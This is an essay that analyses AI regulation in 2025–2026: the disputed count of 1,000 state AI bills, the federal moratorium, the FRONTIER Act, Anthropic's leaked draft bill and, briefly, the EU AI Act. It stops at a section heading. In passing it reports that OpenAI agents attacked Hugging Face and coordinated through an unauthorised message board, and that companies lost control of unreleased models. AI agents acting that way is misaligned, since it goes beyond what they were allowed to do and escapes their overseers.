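While New York's legislators were debating the RAISE Act in spring 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium that would probably have stopped the state from enforcing it. Supporters argued that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that companies could not cope with so many different rules. At a House hearing on 21 May, Representative Jay Obernolte of California called the number "what's lending urgency to this issue", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*.

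The figure of 1,000 state AI bills was correct as a count of bills related to AI, but far too high as a measure of how heavily states were about to regulate AI developers.

### Where the number came from

In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), published on 9 May, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used the figure of 1,000 AI bills to argue that Congress should preempt, or override, state AI laws, or at least pause new ones. They almost certainly got the number from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) announced the same week that the firm's count of state bills had reached 1,000. A month earlier, in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Thierer had told a House working group that there were 743 AI bills in 2024. MultiState's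 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 635 state bills and 107 federal ones for that year, a total of 742, one fewer than Thierer's figure.

MultiState explains on the same page that it defines "AI-related" broadly. The definition covers bills that set up task forces, pay for AI education, or deal with self-driving cars and facial recognition. It also covers "right to compute" bills, which protect the public's access to computing power and which Frazier and Thierer praised. The 1,000 bills therefore included some that supporters of the moratorium wanted states to pass.

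The count also includes duplicates. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and MultiState counts each copy as a separate bill. Thierer later put New York's total at more than 130. If each of those bills had a counterpart in the other chamber, New York was considering about 65 distinct proposals.

Many people who repeated the number dropped the word "related". Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), a law firm's note, described the total as more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". Independent Women (2025), an advocacy group, reported that 26 states had adopted or enacted more than 75 measures and added that some estimates put "this number above 1,000". A reader could easily conclude that states had already passed 1,000 AI laws.

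Other trackers show how much the total depends on the definition of an AI bill. *Debunking The Deregulators*, a fact-check from the Consumer Federation of America (Winters and Weiland, 2025), compared a Vanderbilt University database that includes nearly everything with a much narrower list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which covers only bills that apply to private organisations and are not limited to one sector. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI, and left out those on subjects such as elections and criminal law. Its supplement, *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), gives the total from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). PYMNTS (2025) reported that an NCSL official put the number enacted at about 100.

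| Tracker, 2025 | Scope | Bills | Enacted when counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November | Anything related to AI | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt, August | Anything related to AI | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL, October | Anything related to AI | 1,033 | About 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, October | Could affect private companies | 210 | 11, with 9 more awaiting a governor's decision |
| IAPP, July | Private organisations, all sectors | 56 | 6 |

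The first three trackers reported nearly the same number of bills but different numbers of new laws. Vanderbilt counted 219 by August, while MultiState found only 136 three months later, most likely because they differ on which laws count as AI-related.

### From 1,000 bills to about a dozen laws

During the moratorium debate, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known attempt to break down the number. He asked online, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of the bills were distinct, how hard they would be to comply with, and how many had passed. Nobody pointed him to a full answer, so he went through the bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses.

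Adler concluded that roughly 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90 percent placed no specific requirement on AI developers, and some would have helped the industry. He estimated that about 80 percent of the bills states propose never become law. He wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier AI.

Of the 1,000 bills, his shares imply that 600 are about AI, 60 of those would require something of developers, and 12 of those would become law. His separate figure of 40 is an upper limit on the number of proposals that matter to frontier developers, counted before any fail. The table shows how the result changes if one of the assumptions changes.

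| Assumption | Really about AI | Require something of developers | Become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler's shares | 600 | 60 | 12 |
| 20 percent are not about AI, instead of 40 | 800 | 80 | 16 |
| 80 percent require nothing of developers, instead of 90 | 600 | 120 | 24 |
| 12 percent become law, instead of 20 | 600 | 60 | 7 |

The second step depends most on judgement and also matters most, because a change of ten percentage points doubles the result. For example, a bill that orders hospitals to check an AI tool's advice places no duty on the tool's developer, but the developer may still have to redesign the tool to keep its customers. The last step assumes that bills regulating developers pass as often as other AI bills. They may well pass less often, since companies fight them harder than bills that create a task force.

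MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) puts ten of the year's 136 new laws in its two categories of mandates on developers, close to the 12 that Adler's shares imply. The match is partly luck, because one of the ten is an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles. Only one of the ten, California's SB 53, was aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after MultiState published the list.

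Some people who disliked state AI laws reached a similar conclusion. In August 2025, Dean Ball, an early critic of SB 1047 who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the number "factually accurate" in *What's up with the States?*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. But he wrote that only "several dozen" of the bills were substantively regulatory, which he said was still a lot of potential regulation.

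Winters and Weiland made a weaker argument, that 1,000 bills were only 0.4 percent of the roughly 250,000 that state legislators introduce in a year. That percentage does not measure the burden on AI companies, because the total includes bills on unrelated subjects, such as fishing licences, that would not apply to them.

### The Institute for Family Studies count

In April 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, published another analysis, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), in response to the White House's plan for a national AI law. Using MultiState's figures for 2025, the paper found that states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills, or 12 percent, and that 81 percent of those laws placed no mandate on private companies that develop or use AI.

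Hayden then did his own count and found that 33 of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 contained rules for developers, deployers or both. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an insurer that screens claims with one. The 33 laws also come to 12 percent, but the earlier figure of 12 percent is the share of bills that passed in a single year.

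Hayden's 12 percent is also close to Adler's estimate that 10 percent of genuine AI bills place requirements on developers, but the two figures measure different things. Adler classified proposals, excluded those not really about AI, and counted only requirements on developers. Hayden classified laws, including budget laws that pay for AI research but not laws on self-driving cars, and counted rules for deployers too.

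This difference led Hayden to write, wrongly, that 26 of the laws from 2025 "directly regulated AI companies". MultiState puts 16 of the 26 in its categories for deployers, including one that requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. His total of 33 may also be too low, since he put 69 laws under consumer protection, and many of those set rules for chatbots or for businesses that use AI. But his main conclusion, that few state laws regulate AI developers, is sound.

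### How one law can matter more than 1,000 bills

Even a few laws can be a heavy burden. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told Congress that one or two large states could in effect set the rules for everyone, because companies that operate nationally have to meet the strictest standard. This is the best argument for preemption, and subtracting irrelevant bills from the 1,000 does not answer it. But the 1,000 figure does not support it either, because the argument would be just as strong if California had passed one law and the other states none.

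Later events support Thierer's account of how state laws spread. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to Illinois's frontier bill and endorsed it as part of a "reverse federalism" that would create a national standard in practice. From 2028, a large developer with customers in Illinois will presumably need outside audits wherever it is based. Thierer saw this reach as a danger, but OpenAI evidently came to prefer it to having no common standard.

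The cost of a patchwork also depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose writing a safety plan and running the tests costs a developer $1 million a year, and filing the plan with a state costs $20,000. If ten states pass the same law, the developer pays $1.2 million in total. If ten states each require their own plan and tests, the developer pays $10.2 million.

So far the frontier laws are closer to the first case. New York copied most of its final text from California, and where the two differ, a developer can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. For example, a developer that reports every incident by New York's shorter deadline also meets California's. Audit rules could be harder to reconcile. Frazier and Thierer predicted in 2025 that laboratories would have to find different auditors for different states. Illinois has an audit requirement, and in 2026 California passed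 two bills that create independent verification organisations and require auditors to register by 2029. The prediction will prove right if the two states approve different auditors or demand different tests.

Thierer's complaint about definitions was stronger for bills outside frontier AI. Many of the 2025 bills on discrimination by AI defined terms such as "consequential decisions" and "high-risk" inconsistently. A company selling software that ranks job applicants might have had to assess it in one state but not in another. But MultiState found that states enacted none of that year's bills modelled on Colorado's law.

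Critics of the patchwork of state AI laws have often illustrated it with laws that don't conflict. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, listed a New York measure against replacing government workers with AI, South Carolina's limits on collecting data from minors, and Vermont's requirement to label AI videos of political candidates. A company can obey the last two at once, and the first applies to government. FREOPP, another think tank, gave better examples of states taking different approaches, citing bills in Maryland and Michigan that would make developers liable for design defects and one in Tennessee that would make it a crime to deploy a system that encourages suicide.

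Bill counts can also show where legislatures are heading, and they have risen quickly. NCSL counted 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP. MultiState's broader count rose from under 200 in 2023 to 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 1,561 bills already introduced in 45 states by March 2026.

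The number of new laws has grown more slowly than the number of bills. Between 2024 and 2025, MultiState's count of bills rose by 90 percent, while its count of laws rose by 46 percent, from 99 to 145. The bill count in May 2025 would also have been a poor basis for predicting that many states would pass Colorado-style laws. Ball wrote that legislators in nearly 20 states had taken up Colorado's approach by early 2025, but that those bills then failed almost everywhere. States turned to narrower subjects, such as chatbots that offer therapy.

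### The letters about the moratorium and the Senate vote

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in LexBlog, 2025).

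*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) sets out the moratorium's exceptions. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI like other technology doing a comparable job. A state could therefore have used its ordinary fraud law against a company whose chatbot cheated customers. The exceptions would probably not have protected the RAISE Act or SB 53, because both single out frontier models, and it is hard to think of a comparable technology outside AI.

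Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May to oppose the moratorium, and 260 state legislators did the same in June. Some legislators also wrote to their own members of Congress. The newsletter AZ AI Agenda quotes letters from Arizona lawmakers who complained that the bill would block state laws without putting any federal rules in their place. One of them, Julie Willoughby, had won bipartisan support for a bill to stop health insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a claim. As the newsletter describes it, her bill applied specifically to AI, so she had good reason to think the moratorium would block it.

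Frazier and Thierer replied that states could protect people with laws that don't mention AI. Arizona, for example, could have required a human to approve every denial, whatever software the insurer used. This approach would have worked for Willoughby's bill but not for rules on testing frontier models. They also pointed out that Congress had limited state regulation of the internet in the 1990s without always creating federal rules to replace state ones.

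Civil society groups also campaigned against the moratorium. Public Citizen, a consumer group, published a list of just over 200 state measures that the moratorium could affect. Opponents had reason to make this list long, and supporters had reason to quote the largest number of bills. Each side's count also fits poorly with part of its argument. If most state AI bills were trivial, blocking them would have done the public little harm, and if states could protect people adequately under general laws, there was little reason for alarm about the remaining AI bills either.

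Industry supporters pointed to the cost of complying with many laws at once. In a letter submitted for the House hearing on 21 May, a group of small companies wrote that an inconsistent patchwork "will break startups and small companies like ours". They counted more than 600 "AI-regulation bills" in 2025, well below the figure Obernolte gave at the same hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate earlier in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. But he asked for one light federal framework, which the moratorium did not contain.

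Both sides at the hearing cited the number of bills. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, asked members to imagine a student in a dorm room facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common subject, with 223 bills, was government's own use and oversight of AI, so few students would have had to read most of the bills then pending, even if all of them had passed.

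Supporters in the Senate had to rewrite the moratorium to fit the rules for budget bills, which exclude provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue, but they still could not find enough votes. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a law firm's account, credits attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators with persuading colleagues that it would weaken consumer protection and intrude on states' powers. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

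### The executive order and the number's later use

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also called for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. The framework would leave some areas to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the override still depended on Congress. Several federal bills in 2026 included preemption clauses.

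At the signing, Trump said that AI companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and could not go to 50, News From The States reported. That misdescribed the frontier laws, because neither New York nor California requires approval before a release, although New York makes large developers register.

The draft of the order mentioned the 1,000 bills, but the final text did not, according to Tech Policy Press. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, still used the number at the ceremony. "We have over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI", he said, adding, correctly, that more than 100 had passed. But few of the 1,000 were still "going through" legislatures, because most states had finished their sessions by late November. Most of the bills had also never been meant to regulate AI companies.

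By then Adler, Ball, and Winters and Weiland had published their corrections. Thierer repeated the number to Congress on 18 September, the day Winters and Weiland published theirs. a16z wrote that month that states had proposed "more than 1,000 AI laws", and Crenshaw and Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce raised the total to 1,100 in November. None of these statements separated rules for developers from other AI rules. In March 2026 Sacks spoke of 1,200 bills, which Hayden took to mean bills introduced that year. His figure matches MultiState's total for 2025, but MultiState's count for 2026 was already much higher.

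The order has had little visible effect on the states. By September 2026, MultiState judged that the federal threats had been ineffective, noting that the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and that nobody had filed a lawsuit. This account omitted that the Justice Department had joined a suit that Elon Musk's xAI brought in April against Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado replaced that law a month later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July. In Texas, legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November for a session that opens in January 2027.

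## The federal bills of 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

Only Congress could pass the national AI framework that President Trump's order had called for. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a draft. A year earlier, Obernolte had cited the 1,000 state bills to support a moratorium that offered no federal rules in return. The new draft included duties for AI companies, so people now argued whether those duties were strong enough to justify giving up the state laws.

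### The Great American AI Act draft

The draft of 4 June runs to 269 pages and would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Much of it concerns subjects other than frontier models, such as schools and labour-market data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's rules for frontier models, which cover transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and "independent verification organizations" (outside auditors). The federal testing centre CAISI would supervise those auditors with $100 million a year for three years, according to the legal research group LawAI.

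Broadband Breakfast's opening sentence overstated the scope of the override by describing a freeze on state AI laws in general. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explained more carefully that the draft would limit state rules on developing models but leave other state AI rules alone. According to eWeek, backers said one standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state.

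Opponents mostly objected to overriding state laws, not to the federal duties. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the framework "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards" (quoted in Your AI Reference, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but said its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

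### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier part of the plan as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
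|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it; register with the Commerce Department |
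| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

If a developer's plan promises one test for biological weapons risk per model, the developer passes the compliance audit by running that test. The licensed auditor of a very large developer would also have to consider whether one test is enough. California's SB 53 leaves that judgement to the developer.

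The bill defines adequate safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $30 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass.

Supporters overstated how strictly the bill would enforce this standard. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wrote that the bill holds both AI companies and their auditors "accountable to it". An auditor could lose its licence for approving unsafe models, but a company would not be fined for failing the standard itself. The fines, of up to $1 million a day, are for companies that fail to hire an auditor, refuse it access or don't respond to its findings. The bill also doesn't expressly require companies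 to carry out the auditor's recommendations, although the Commerce Department could add that requirement by regulation.

The bill's incident rules are clearer than SB 53's. Loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. The theft of model weights would count too, whereas New York's final law counts it only if it results in death or injury.

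Its most forceful provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. The secretary could issue a provisional order without court approval and, in an emergency, without warning the company. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse after 45 days at most unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until the order was final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it, so a company could have to keep a model offline for about six weeks before a court considered whether the secretary was right.

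Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Fathom praised the bill for letting auditors improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September.

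### Which state laws it would override

The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower than the June draft's. It covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects covered. But the FRONTIER Act's override has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

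Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. The bill's text is less clear, because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers. California could argue that SB 53, already in force, imposes nothing new. A court might well reject that argument, given what the sponsors wanted, but deleting the word "new" would avoid the lawsuit.

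The timing is a bigger problem. eWeek reported that opponents warned preemption could block state protections before a stronger federal replacement existed. The warning fits the FRONTIER Act because its override of state laws has no delayed start, while developers would get a year to publish their safety plans. The licensed audits would take longer. If the Commerce Department wrote its rules in six months and licensed the first auditor three months later, the largest developers would not need to hire one until 21 months after the bill became law.

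The override also protects developers of AI models of any size from state rules on the three subjects, while the federal duties start at 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If better training methods made a model of 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the bill would impose no federal duties on its developer and would stop California from requiring a safety plan. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because small models might prove as dangerous as large ones.

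### Three letters in September 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face, and warnings from people inside the AI companies, led to three open letters in September.

| Letter | Addressed to | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter, 16 September | Senate leaders | 20 organisations and 5 individuals | Binding safety standards set by government |
| Trahan and Beyer letter, 16 September | House leaders | 10 members of the House | Immediate action on bipartisan AI bills |
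| State legislators' letter, September | AI companies | 5 legislators from California, New York and Illinois | An agreement to pace the development of more powerful models |

Encode, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signatories of the coalition letter that ARI (2026) published. The signatories also wanted mandatory independent evaluations and a federal law that set a minimum and let states go further. The letter does not mention the FRONTIER Act, which would only partly meet these demands. The bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety plans and would require audits of large developers, but it would stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

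Representative Don Beyer of Virginia led the House letter with Trahan, and Obernolte signed it. In the passages quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), the members asked for "an urgent Congressional response" but took no position on what should happen to state laws. They noted that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills and that others were ready for committees to consider. The FRONTIER Act was not among the approved bills, so it could only belong to the second group.

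Without waiting for Congress, the state legislators who wrote the three laws that the FRONTIER Act targets, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". According to Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the agreement would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and outsiders would verify the agreement. This could have worked faster than a law, but only if every leading company joined, since one that stayed out could overtake the rest. Competitors that agree to slow product development could also violate antitrust law.

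Most claims about recent incidents in the letters and press releases were accurate. Trahan's office referred to "the OpenAI agent cyberattacks on Hugging Face", which matches press reports of the attack. Wiener's office added that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, citing new reports that it did not name. It also correctly said that OpenAI had rated its new model GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

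The coalition exaggerated in two places. Its letter referred to AI models "committing cybersecurity crimes", but a crime requires a guilty person, and no court had found anyone guilty. The coalition also wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments. But SB 53 had required large developers to publish safety plans and risk assessments since January 2026, and in September the Midas Project used OpenAI's published documents to accuse the company of breaking its plan. The coalition had better support for its complaint that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. California's attorney general later made loss of control part of his case against OpenAI.

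Wiener's office also got some history wrong when it wrote that New York "built on SB 53" with the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed the bill before Newsom signed SB 53, and only Governor Hochul's later rewrite copied the California law.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". When the company published that framework in June, it said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, Quartz (2026) reported.

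Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
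| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; a model that acts alone in a cyberattack or serious crime; a model that evades control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model that evades its developer's controls |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
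| How courts treat the department's view | They can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | They decide every question afresh |
| Auditors of the largest developers | Need a licence, which the department can revoke | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Reporting an imminent risk | Within 72 hours of the auditor's finding | Within 72 hours of the end of the assessment |
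| Federal safety standards | The department sets minimum requirements for safety plans and audits | The department cannot set standards for auditors or for what counts as safe |
| State laws overridden | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, plus state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The difference in reporting deadlines could matter. Suppose an auditor starts a three-month assessment and discovers in the second week that a model can help make a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have to tell the secretary within three days. Under Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, the auditor would not have to report the finding until after the assessment ended, more than two months later.

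Anthropic's draft was better in some respects. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an otherwise scathing article for Transformer, Hashim (2026) praises the draft's rules on companies' security. He also liked its provisions for models that escape containment and for the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

### What the critics said

Many of the draft's critics had campaigned for frontier AI laws. Bullock attacked the self-certified auditors, predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The reasoning is sound, since developers would choose and pay the auditors, and a strict auditor could lose customers without gaining anything.

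The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem but not remove it. Developers would still choose their own auditors, though a lenient auditor would risk losing its licence. The bill would also make licensed auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they have assessed, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to lenient audits.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". Calvin complained, according to Hashim, that it required a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it unblocked. The omission may matter less than Calvin implied, because the department would already have had to prove an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion, so the judge would know how serious the risk was. But courts normally weigh the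 harm on both sides before they issue this kind of order, and a law that listed only one side would favour the developer in a close case.

Calvin also argued that the draft probably made it harder than under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model. That depends on who seeks the order, because the draft would give the Commerce Department an express route to court but take one away from state officials. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. If the draft had been law when California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance a month later, OpenAI could have argued that the draft barred any court order suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act leaves general state laws, such as public nuisance law, in place.

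Both bills limit who can suspend a model, but some coverage treated this as unique to Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, noted that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for federal officials, including the president, when they act on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

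Hashim's broadest criticism was that the draft could not adapt. If auditors proved too lenient, the Commerce Department could not tighten the rules, and the states could not step in. Only Congress could fix the problem, and Congress had not yet passed any frontier AI law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, made the same point to him.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement with rebuttals. Cimino wrote that the draft put the June framework into legislative language because congressional offices had wanted to see it as a bill. The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, including recent ideas from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about pacing AI development.

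Cimino defended the harm thresholds by saying they came directly from California law. The numbers do match those in SB 53, but there they determine which risks a developer must write about, while in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may stop a model. A high threshold does less damage in SB 53, where the public loses only some disclosure about smaller dangers. Still, the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for the same purpose as Anthropic's draft, so the thresholds were a poor reason to prefer the Act. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider them.

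He wrote that the power to block a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the proposal to the rules for urgent workplace dangers, under which the government also has to go to court. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as Zvi, replied that under those rules a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the government can in effect act before the employer can contest it. He also thought the comparison understated the stakes, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

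Cimino had a fair point about abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary with a grudge against a company could take its model offline for weeks. Anthropic had reason to worry because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. But a law can guard against abuse without making the government win its whole case first. For example, a judge could review a provisional order within a few days while the model stayed offline.

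Cimino also said the aim was to let the department ask for a block "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". According to Hashim, the draft required the department to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, and required the court to defer to neither. An evaluator's warning would therefore have carried less weight in court than Cimino's description suggests.

Anthropic conceded the most on preemption. Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. He said the new version would "better match the intentions" of the framework. Days earlier, the spokesperson had told Politico that the draft represented the framework's proposals.

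The company retreated further on December 7. Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also described the text as less than a formal bill, although the company's spokesperson had called it "this bill" in October and urged Congress to act on its policies.

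The Senate had not agreed on a bill of its own by late October. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing one before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the headline does not specify the disagreements.

### Did Anthropic act out of self-interest?

Critics have long claimed that AI companies benefit financially from calling for regulation. In 2024 they usually argued that the largest developers wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The question of money came up again in June 2026, when The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing of Anthropic's framework "deliberate". It noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was also fighting the Pentagon.

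The leaked draft does not fit the 2024 version of the claim, that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. A company with that aim would have asked for costly audits and strict licensing, but Anthropic proposed letting auditors certify themselves. Hashim and Mowshowitz instead accused it of protecting its own business from the government. That financial interest is real, since a developer that earned $40 billion a year from one model would lose almost $5 billion of revenue in a 45-day suspension.

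Cimino answered that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it constrained state or federal regulation, so Anthropic had to address their concerns if it wanted to help advance the debate. This would be more convincing if there had been no stronger bill, but by October a Republican and a Democrat had already introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included licensed auditors and a faster way to stop a model. That bill had not visibly moved since July, though, so Anthropic may have believed that a weaker one had a better chance.

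No one can prove either explanation without the company's internal messages, and both may be true. The motive does not affect the comparison of the two texts, which was the critics' best evidence.

### How the sides have changed since 2024

In 2024 the accusations that supporters of a safety bill were misdescribing it came mainly from investors. In 2025 Encode and Anthropic both supported SB 53. By October 2026 Encode's general counsel was disputing Anthropic's account of its own safety bill. He preferred a bill whose lead author, a Republican, had backed the moratorium on state laws.

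Some members of Congress have also changed position. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, is now a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let one official suspend a model before any court had heard the case, whereas SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to go to a judge.

Anthropic's position has changed less than the reaction to its draft suggests. In 2024 it already wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only in narrow cases, such as an imminent catastrophic risk. The 2026 draft again made imminent risk the test for stopping a model. But SB 1047's supporters had needed Anthropic's help to pass any law at all, and by the time the draft leaked, three states had passed a law.

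## European companies' letters against the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly regulates particular uses of AI, and only a small part of it resembles the American frontier bills. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or grading exams. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added that chapter after the Commission proposed the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

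Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for severe risks and reduce them, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

The voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

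### The €31 billion estimate

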